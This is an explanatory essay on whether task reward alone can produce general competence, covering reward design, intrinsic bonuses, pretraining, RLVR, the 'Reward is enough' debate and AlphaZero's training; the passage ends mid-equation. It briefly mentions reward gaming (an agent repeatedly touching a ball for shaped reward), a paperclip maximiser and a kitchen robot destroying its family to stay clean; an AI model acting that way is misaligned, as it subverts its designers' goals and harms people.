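# Large-scale reinforcement learning as a test of whether task reward alone produces general competence

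## Task reward, intrinsic bonuses, pretraining and generality explained

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. A designer decides what earns reward. Some researchers hold that reward for success at a task, in a rich enough environment, would by itself produce general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) states this view most directly. Others think that task reward provides too little information, and that an agent also needs a built-in drive such as curiosity, or knowledge learned from data before any reward arrives.

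Three lines of work are often cited as evidence. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program rewarded only for the result of each game. It started from random play and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world, that then scored in games they had never encountered in training. The most recent line is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a language model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

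Each of these examples is limited as evidence that task reward alone produces general competence. AlphaZero needed a separate network for every game, XLand's training process kept changing the tasks, and RLVR starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. How much these limitations matter depends on what "reward alone" and "general" mean, and people on both sides use these terms loosely.

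### Agent, environment and return

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a chess program, a robot's controller or a language model. Everything outside the agent is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, acts, and gets a reward, which is often zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi$. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its numerical parameters, or weights.

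What counts is cumulative reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Chance may enter through the policy or the environment, so the learning algorithm aims at the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

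Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes played with policy $\pi$. The discount gives early rewards more weight than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The formula doesn't restrict what earns the reward. A reward that measures success at the task itself, such as a won game or a correct answer, is called task reward. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, only at the end of the game. XLand gave the agent 1 at every time step in which its goal was met (being near a purple sphere, for example) and 0 otherwise. Training on task reward alone still requires someone to design the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this job as translating abstract goals into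 concrete, quantifiable rewards.

### A maze with one distant goal

Task reward is often sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, each with two exits, one leading to the next junction and the other back to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal behind the tenth junction and no reward for anything else. An untrained agent picks exits at random, so its chance of making ten right choices in a row is $(1/2)^{10}$, about one in a thousand. With twenty junctions, it is about one in a million. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every return is zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one policy above another.

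An intrinsic bonus is one remedy. It is an extra reward, computed from the agent's own experience and independent of task success, and the agent learns from the sum:

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

The number $\beta \geq 0$ sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1 the first time the agent takes a particular exit and 0 ever after, and that $\beta = 0.1$. An untried exit then adds 0.1 to the total reward and a familiar one adds nothing, so until the agent finds the goal, it can get reward only by trying new exits. The maze has ten wrong exits, and each gives a bonus once, so an agent that followed the bonus perfectly would land back at the start at most ten times before reaching the goal. Real learners follow it less perfectly. From then on, the goal gives a reward of 1 on every visit, the bonuses run out, and total reward is again equal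 to task reward.

Practical methods differ in what they count as new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes curiosity-driven bonuses, which reward transitions that the agent predicts badly or is uncertain about, from episodic bonuses, which reward states it has not yet visited in the current episode. Methods also differ in how they set $\beta$. Researchers typically fix it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the right value may vary between tasks and between stages of training.

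Weighting the intrinsic bonus too heavily can swamp the task reward. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tried weights from 0 to 5 in a small maze of four rooms, and at 5 the agent practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had decayed. A bonus that never decays is worse because it amounts to a different reward function, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and the policy that maximises it may not be the best one for the task. That is a reason to shrink the weight as training goes on.

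The maze also shows an ambiguity in the claim that agents "need" curiosity. The bonus there determines whether the agent finds the goal in reasonable time, but the agent ends up doing what task reward alone would have favoured. A defender of reward alone can accept that bonuses greatly reduce training and still maintain that the task supplied the objective. An opponent can reply that the reduction in attempts grows with the maze, from roughly a hundredfold with ten junctions to roughly fifty-thousandfold with twenty, so that in a long enough maze the agent will not, in practice, learn without the bonus. Both are right about the maze, so showing only that an agent succeeded with a bonus does little to settle their disagreement.

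### Shaped rewards and random noise

Designers can also deal with a sparse reward by adding credit for intermediate steps, which is called a shaped reward. In the maze, this could be 0.1 for every junction passed. The designer has to know which way the goal lies to assign that credit, whereas the novelty bonus would be the same wherever the goal was.

Shaping can go wrong. Take a football-playing agent with extra reward for touching the ball: it might learn, in Murphy's example, to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. One form of shaping is safe, though. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the payments then cancel, all but the two at the ends:

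$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so the best policy does not change. Murphy also cites a proof that, for an agent that stores a separate value for each state, this kind of shaping is equivalent to initializing those value estimates to $\Phi$. Such shaping therefore gives the agent prior knowledge through the reward.

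The literature does not consistently distinguish these terms. For example, *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* uses "shaped reward" for the sum of task reward and bonus, so it is worth checking the formula before relying on a claim about shaping.

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and it is distinct from both devices. An agent that always took the best-looking action might never discover a better one. The simplest fix is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule: with probability $1-\epsilon$ take the action that looks best, and with probability $\epsilon$ take a random one. The Deep Q-Network, an early neural-network player of Atari games, explored in this way, and *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contrasted its own bonuses with this approach. Random choice adds nothing to the reward and does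 not steer the agent towards the unfamiliar, so in the maze the agent still has only its one chance in a thousand.

AlphaZero learned without a curiosity bonus, but it too relied on noise to explore, adding it to the move probabilities that guided its search.

### Pretraining, and reward for checked answers

Self-supervised pretraining puts the learning before the reward. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise the log-likelihood of the text:

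$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network assigned to $x_t$, the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6, so the sum rises as the network assigns more probability to what people wrote. This training requires no hand-labeled data and produces a base model.

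In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes answers to questions and a program checks them. In the version from *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, a correct answer earns a fixed reward $\alpha$ and any other answer earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable.

Task reward provides much less information than pretraining. Pretraining on a thousand-token text provides a thousand targets, while a thousand-token answer receives a single reward that is applied equally to every token, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses the weakness that a correct proof with a single typo scores no better than a complete fabrication.

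If none of the sampled answers is correct, there is no success to reinforce, and the model has the same problem as the untrained agent in the maze. Pretraining makes correct answers more likely. A base model that gets a question right one time in ten has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. A network with random weights, which emits more or less random tokens, would practically never succeed. An impressive RLVR result on its own is therefore little evidence of what reward could do without pretraining.

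### Four meanings of "general"

The AlphaZero paper's title refers to a "general" algorithm, and the XLand paper's title refers to "generally" capable agents. These are different claims of generality, and there are at least two others.

Generality sometimes means having many skills within one task. Before AlphaZero, researchers had studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective. In arguing for reward, Silver and colleagues point out that a single reward for winning produced all of these abilities and integrated them. This breadth is real, but it is limited to Go.

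In the AlphaZero paper, "general" describes the algorithm, not any single trained agent. Silver and colleagues trained a new instance for each of chess, shogi and Go, using the same network architecture and the same settings except for the scale of the exploration noise. A method that can be retrained for many tasks is valuable, but the instance trained on chess had not learned Go.

XLand's claim is that a single trained agent succeeds on held-out tasks, which are used only for testing. Murphy distinguishes generalising across states inside one environment from generalising across environments. A chess program that copes with an unfamiliar position generalises across states, while an XLand agent that plays Capture the Flag without having trained on it comes closer to generalising across environments.

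The most demanding sense of generality is transfer to a different kind of task, though no sharp boundary separates a new kind of task from a new task. XLand's held-out games share a control interface, a physics engine and a small set of objects with the training games. Going from mathematics to essay writing is a bigger change. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) attributes DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering to reward training that focused narrowly on reasoning tasks.

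General competence means that one trained agent succeeds at many different tasks, including tasks it did not train on. An agent with many skills in one game does not meet this definition, and neither does an algorithm that must be retrained for each task. Silver and colleagues would dispute part of this distinction. They argue that an environment as rich as the natural world contains so many subgoals that doing well in it would already require general intelligence, so mastering that one task would amount to general competence. That may be true of such an environment, but mastering Go is clearly not the same as general competence.

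### Four conditions of a clean test

An experiment that put "reward alone" to the test as directly as possible would meet four conditions.

1. The network starts with random weights, so that its competence cannot come from earlier data.
2. The reward comes from the task only, without an intrinsic bonus or shaping.
3. The designers supply no curriculum (a rule, fixed or automatic, that chooses which tasks the agent trains on and when) and no other help, such as human demonstrations.
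4. The evaluation uses held-out tasks.

None of these is as clear-cut as it looks. A network that starts with random weights still has an architecture that somebody chose, and the AlphaZero paper notes that Go suits convolutional networks (networks that apply the same filters at every point of the board) because its rules are the same across the board. AlphaZero also started with the rules of each game. An agent whose only reward comes from the task can still learn from other signals. It may learn to predict its observations so that it can plan better, which Silver and colleagues accept as a legitimate way to maximise reward. Someone who believes that the agent's competence comes from prediction will not want to credit it to reward.

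Self-play raises the same difficulty. An agent that trains against current or earlier copies of itself meets stronger opponents as it improves. Stooke and colleagues define an XLand task as a world, a game and the policies of the other players. By that definition, self-play continually changes the task and so acts as a curriculum, even though nobody designed one.

An experiment can be informative without meeting all four conditions. AlphaZero started from random weights and trained only on task reward, so it is good evidence on whether superhuman play requires a bonus, even though it was not tested on held-out games. Comparing two runs that differ only in whether they use a bonus can show the bonus's effect, even if both start from a pretrained network. Each unmet condition leaves open another explanation for the result, which a second experiment can sometimes rule out.

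Failures are harder to interpret than successes. An agent that met every condition and learned little might have needed a richer environment or more training, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would require. One negative run can therefore hardly refute their hypothesis. Controlled comparisons, which change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, provide stronger evidence.

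## The argument that reward is enough, and the objections to it

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and three colleagues, all then at DeepMind, propose a hypothesis about what intelligence is for and a conjecture about which machines will acquire it. They report no new experiments.

"Reward is enough" hypothesises that an agent's intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, can be explained by how it helps the agent earn more reward. It gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and bluff about the hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Perception, memory and social intelligence therefore all serve the same goal. The hypothesis does not specify how to build such an agent.

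The conjecture is that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will, in practice, develop sophisticated intelligence. One can accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture. For example, a biologist might agree that a squirrel's memory exists because it helps the squirrel eat, but doubt that any program could acquire such a memory in a feasible time with hunger as its only reward signal.

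Both claims differ from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be written as maximising expected cumulative reward. They also go beyond the trivial point that a designer can produce a behaviour, such as writing grammatical sentences, by rewarding it directly. Silver and colleagues expect abilities to appear as by-products of rewards that don't specify them.

### Pebbles in a single complex world

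Suppose an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may need to tell pebbles apart, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones to collect many. To collect even more, it may need to persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. They infer that the choice of reward may not matter much, since many different rewards would call for the same abilities.

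What the agent learns in this example depends mostly on the environment. In an empty room with a pebble dispenser, the same reward would teach an agent little more than to press the dispenser. "Reward is enough" is therefore shorthand for reward plus a world in which a wide range of abilities helps the agent earn it.

Silver and colleagues' account of generality also relies on the variety of the natural world. Researchers usually test generality by giving an agent many separate tasks, whereas Silver and colleagues describe one long stream of experience in one environment. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day and may also be injured or face a drought, so it has to apply what it learned in past situations to new ones. On this view, unfamiliar situations arise within that stream, so there is no separate set of held-out tasks. The claim is hard to compare with experiments because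 nobody has trained an agent in a simulated world as varied as the natural one, and success on a fixed list of held-out games is at best a proxy for the generality they describe.

Silver and colleagues consider whether learning from data could be enough instead. They reply that unsupervised learning finds patterns in observations but provides no principle for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human examples does provide actions, but may limit the agent to what people already do. They make a similar argument about offline data, a fixed set of recordings. Recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, and in a complex world the recordings will often lack the data an agent needs for its current problem. An agent that interacts with the world can find and correct gaps in its knowledge.

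These replies are good reasons to think that an agent that must surpass its examples needs more than data, but not that it can do without data. Someone who favours pretraining can accept them all and propose training on text first and on reward afterwards. The point about action selection is also weaker for language models than for, say, image classifiers. People produce text by acting, so a model that predicts text can already write an answer or a plan, even if the plan is no better than those it learned from.

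### What the paper concedes, and what could count against it

The paper claims less than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee sample-efficient learning, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning will fail. They also accept that some knowledge may be innate. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and in an artificial agent the designer provides such knowledge.

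Besides predicting its observations, the agent may learn from its own estimates of future reward or by watching other agents. Its environment may contain teachers and libraries. An agent that learned to predict the books in its library because this helped it earn reward later would fit the paper's account, while doing something close to self-supervised pretraining.

A footnote adds that the agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal, as long as it serves that goal. The designer of the pebble collector could therefore give it an intrinsic bonus for visiting new beaches and stay within the paper's terms. This matters for the dispute about curiosity, because an experiment showing that agents fail without such a bonus would be evidence against the claim that task reward alone suffices, but hardly any against Silver and colleagues' position.

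The hypothesis in "Reward is enough" is hard to disprove. The paper defines a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", so an agent that fails to do so is not evidence against the hypothesis. Lecture slides from McGill University, where co-author Precup teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment, which seems a fair description of this part. A relevant counterexample would be an agent that earned close to the maximum reward in a rich environment through a shortcut, without perception, planning or the other abilities. Even then, a defender could answer that the environment was not rich enough, unless the researchers had set a standard for richness before the run.

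The conjecture is more open to contrary evidence. Suppose that, as researchers increased the computation and the variety of the environment, agents trained on reward from random weights levelled off while otherwise identical pretrained agents kept improving. If that happened with several learning algorithms, the conjecture would look weak. The claim that the choice of reward matters little is easier to test. Researchers could train copies of one agent in the same world, rewarding some for collecting pebbles, some for conserving battery life and some for surviving, and then compare their skills. Large differences would count against the claim. The reply about offline learning would be undermined if a system trained only on recordings reliably found strategies far better than any in its data. None of these results would be a refutation, but each should lower a reasonable person's confidence.

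### Knowledge supplied by the designers

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat objects that the argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then explaining intelligence by reward maximisation only renames it. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

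The objection that reward is an empty explanation has some force where nobody can measure the reward independently. If any behaviour of a squirrel or a person is taken as proof that some reward lies behind it, citing that reward explains nothing. But the designer of an artificial agent specifies its reward before training, so researchers can test whether an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles learns to navigate, and it might not.

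Roitblat also objects that designers build in knowledge without counting it. He recalls a 1986 neural network that learned English past tenses, apparently by a general mechanism. Critics later showed that its way of representing sounds already contained the information it needed. He thinks AlphaZero has the same problem. Its designers gave it the rules, a tree of possible moves, a method for searching the tree and a network that takes a board position and returns move probabilities. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and there is no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. He credits most of the achievement to the human work of reducing the game to this form.

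Silver and colleagues can answer that they allow for knowledge by design, as the gazelle example shows. That answer is consistent, but the more an agent's designers supply, the less its success shows about reward, and the paper sets no limit on what they may supply. Roitblat's observation is therefore most useful for interpreting experiments. Readers can list what the agent received before the first reward and ask whether a different designer, working on an unfamiliar problem, could have supplied it.

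He also argues that reward can select among available actions but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat. This is right about elementary actions but doubtful about the sequences an agent can build from them. A Go program chooses only among legal moves, yet there are too many possible sequences for its designers to have listed the good ones, and some of AlphaZero's openings were new to professional players. A language model could likewise write an open-ended range of proofs from a fixed vocabulary. For such systems, the harder problem is finding good sequences among the bad ones.

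### Several objectives in one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of the argument, agreeing that reward maximisation could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even the beginnings of language. They object to a scalar reward, meaning a single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds, and Vamplew and colleagues think an agent should receive a vector, with a separate reward for each objective.

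Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. That is true, but a weighted sum can make some good compromises unreachable. Take a delivery robot scored on speed and care, with three possible policies. A reckless one scores (10, 0), a timid one (0, 10) and a balanced one (4, 4). If speed has weight $w$ and care has weight $1-w$, the combined scores are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever the weight,

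$$\max\big(10w,\;10(1-w)\big)\;\geq\;5\;>\;4,$$

so the balanced policy never wins. An owner who wants at least 3 on both measures cannot get it by adjusting $w$.

The owner could instead give the robot a reward equal to the smaller of its two totals at the end of each run. The policies would then receive 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced one would score highest. A single number is enough here if it doesn't have to be a weighted sum, although the robot now gets no reward until the run ends. But if any gain in care, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, and both vary continuously, no numerical score can reproduce the ordering. If the list of outcomes is finite, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on care can reproduce it. In practice, this limit probably matters less than the difficulty of choosing the right formula.

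A more practical objection is that an agent trained only on a combined reward must learn again when priorities change, because it has no record of how each objective contributed. An agent with separate rewards can learn policies for several trade-offs at once and switch between them. This is a substantial advantage, since general competence includes success at tasks outside training.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider an objection to their own argument. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with many separate drives. A computer agent trained on a single numerical reward might likewise construct internal rewards of its own. They do not rule this out, but argue that designing several objectives into the agent is more practical than waiting for it to discover them. This is an argument about good engineering, so it does not refute the conjecture.

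Their last objection is about safety. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make them. In a short restatement, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues conclude that even if scalar reward were sufficient for general intelligence, it would not be sufficient for AI aligned with human values. The safety objection is a serious reason not to build the pebble collector, but it assumes that the pebble collector would be competent.

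### Optimisation and invention

Silver and colleagues also imagined a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would need language to predict mess and social skill to encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that the robot could equally keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer therefore has to add constraints, which bring human intelligence into the system.

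This example is a weaker objection to the hypothesis than it seems, because a robot that eliminated every source of mess would still need perception, planning and a good deal of motor control. But the robot could skip the conversation with the children, so the example does show that a reward need not produce the particular abilities its designer had in mind. This is a reason to be less confident than Silver and colleagues are when inferring abilities from goals.

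Much of Glukhov's case concerns people. He points out that criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they could by other means and that most innovators capture little of the value they create, so reward seems to explain neither group's behaviour well. One could count "calling" or "fulfilment" as part of the reward, but he says it then becomes impossible to identify what the person is maximising. He also regards the programme as a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and reinforcement. These are reasonable doubts about reward as a theory of human conduct, but they give little evidence about what an artificial agent with a known reward would learn.

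His distinction between optimisation and invention bears more directly on the dispute. To send a message through a noisy channel, one can repeat it $N$ times. Glukhov writes the resulting trade-off as

$$R(N)\propto-\alpha f^{N}-\beta N,$$

where $f^N$ reflects the chance of an error, which shrinks with every repetition, and $\beta N$ is the cost of transmission. An optimiser can find the best $N$. Block codes work differently: they add a short summary to each block of data, from which the receiver can repair errors. One well-known block code protects 4 bits against any single error by sending 7 bits in total, while simple repetition needs 12. Glukhov maintains that no amount of adjusting $N$ leads to this idea, and that an agent trained on a single reward could never invent it.

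The first half is correct, because a block code is not a value of $N$, but the second half does not follow. An agent that could choose any encoding scheme, and that received reward for accuracy minus cost, would earn more from the block code than from repetition. But the reward does not lead the agent to the block code, since most half-built block codes are probably worse than repetition. Whether reward can produce inventions like this therefore depends on whether the agent ever tries one.

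### How much information a reward carries

This problem can be put into numbers. A pass/fail reward carries the most information when the result is hardest to predict. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass/fail reward carries an average of exactly 1 bit of information per attempt when the agent's probability of success is $p=0.5$. At $p=0.001$ it carries about 0.011 bits, because the agent almost always fails and could have predicted that. The probability that sixteen attempts at that rate all fail is $0.999^{16}$, or about 98%.

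A learner that starts from nothing would have a far lower chance of success than 0.001. Suppose a question has one correct answer, five tokens long, and the model picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 40,000. There are $40{,}000^5$ possible strings, so the chance of a match is about $10^{-23}$. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take around three million years on average.

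| Situation | Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts to first success, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-token answer | $10^{-23}$ | $8\times10^{-22}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| One random token | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0004 | 40,000 |
| Weak but informed model | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| Better model | 0.1 | 0.47 | 10 |
| Game against an equal, no draws | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Reading the correct answer once, by contrast, would give the random model about 76 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of text, because most of the bits in a book, unlike those in task reward, are irrelevant to any particular task. But the relevance of reward doesn't help an agent that has never succeeded.

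Dense rewards greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. If the checker gave credit for each correct token in order, and the agent kept the tokens it had got right, it would need about $5\times40{,}000=200{,}000$ attempts instead of $10^{23}$. But the checker could do this only if somebody had already given it every token of the answer. Other environments give partial credit without anyone having to work out the intermediate steps. For example, an agent that collects two pebbles an hour instead of one gets twice the reward. Silver and colleagues state explicitly that learning over a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

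Value learning spreads a reward backwards to the actions that led to it. In one common form, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it applies

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. In the maze with ten junctions, the first success teaches the agent the right exit at the tenth junction. The next success then needs only nine lucky choices, and it teaches the exit at the ninth. On average, ten successes take

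$$1{,}024+512+\dots+2=2{,}046$$

attempts. Half of these come before the first success, when every estimate is still zero and value learning has nothing to spread. The method makes better use of rewards the agent has found, and leaves the chance of finding the first one where it was. Learning to predict observations is different in this respect, since it provides a target at every step, whether or not the agent has ever earned a reward.

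Self-play keeps the success rate near one half because the opponent improves along with the learner. A beginner that plays only champions may win one game in a thousand and learn 0.011 bits from each result. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half its games and learns close to 1 bit from each, nearly ninety times as much. This works as long as games between beginners produce winners often enough. It also requires a task that is a contest, because a mathematical question with a fixed answer does not become easier when the model asking it is weak.

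So the information objection shows that an agent needs a reasonable chance of early success, not that reward is too poor a signal in general. That chance can come from partial credit in the environment, evenly matched opponents or earlier knowledge. The conjecture therefore depends on whether rich environments offer a graded path from easy successes to hard ones. The pebble world does at first, because the agent is rewarded for each pebble. The step from gathering pebbles to founding a corporation looks much less gradual, because the agent might go months without collecting any.

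### Positions held now

Silver and Sutton have since changed the emphasis of the claim. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They grant that language models trained on human data have achieved sweeping generality. That wording allows for a start on human data, which "enough" seemed to exclude, although they expect experience to matter far more in the end.

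Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder reports in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. His agents would learn by trial and error over months or years, using world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of actions. In remarks to *Wired* reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable source.

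The company has plenty of money to try. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, Kahn (2026) put its value at $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

Sutton, by contrast, founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed. The lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asks for fundamentally new ideas. He had made a similar argument in a 2025 lecture, where, according to a summary by the blogger galtay, he said the main obstacle to superintelligence is inadequate learning algorithms. On this view, the successes and failures of today's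 agents trained on reward alone are only weak evidence about whether reward is enough.

Coverage of both companies has focused on their aims, funding, hardware and staff. It is unclear whether either has published an experiment relevant to the conjecture, and their plans and valuations are not evidence for it.

Other researchers would still start with pretraining. The Decoder reports that some at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe that language models can achieve a lot. The figures above favour their approach at the start of training, and they can still accept that reward later teaches things the text did not contain. Their concern with how training starts is compatible with Silver's worry that a system built on human knowledge will stay close to that knowledge. If both are right, the practical question is how much human data an agent needs before it can learn the rest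 from reward.

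## Game players trained from random weights

Board and video games provided the first large-scale evidence of how much a network that starts out knowing almost nothing can learn from reward. The main runs, from 2015 to 2019, were mostly demonstrations. A program that reaches superhuman strength proves that its training method can work, but one successful run rarely shows which parts of the method mattered.

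### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, first learned from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals (DeepMind, 2017). One network learned to predict expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, and a second learned to predict the winner. A version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

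AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also dropped AlphaGo's handcrafted input features and its rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end to judge a position. They merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, started it from random weights and trained it by having it play itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

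The network design had also changed, so that score doesn't show that human data is worthless. When Silver and colleagues tested the designs on a fixed set of games, switching to a residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers) added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added around another 600. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so both design changes brought large gains, independent of removing human games.

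In a second comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict human moves, and it reached 60.4% accuracy. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. However, the human-trained network only imitated human moves and never learned from reward. The fairest opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also kept the handcrafted features and rollouts, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of human data. A controlled experiment in 9×9 Go, discussed in the section on pretraining, comes closer to doing so. The matches do establish that superhuman Go does not require human games.

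AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples by rotation and reflection. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use this technique. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported match results for all three games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

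| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games | 13 days |

The 2017 preprint's 24-hour figure holds for chess and shogi in the published paper, but in Go, AlphaZero took 30 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result was probably not due to luck.

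### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Neither provides useful information when the weights are random.

Before every move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations. During training, the search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, always choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

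$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This formula is from the AlphaGo Zero paper. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found by earlier simulations after move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum is over all legal moves $b$, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A move therefore scores highly if it has worked well so far, or if the network gives it a high probability and few simulations have tried it.

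When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path. If the game is over, the search uses the actual result instead. After the last simulation, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and picks its move from them. The same network plays both sides this way until the game ends with result $z$.

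Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

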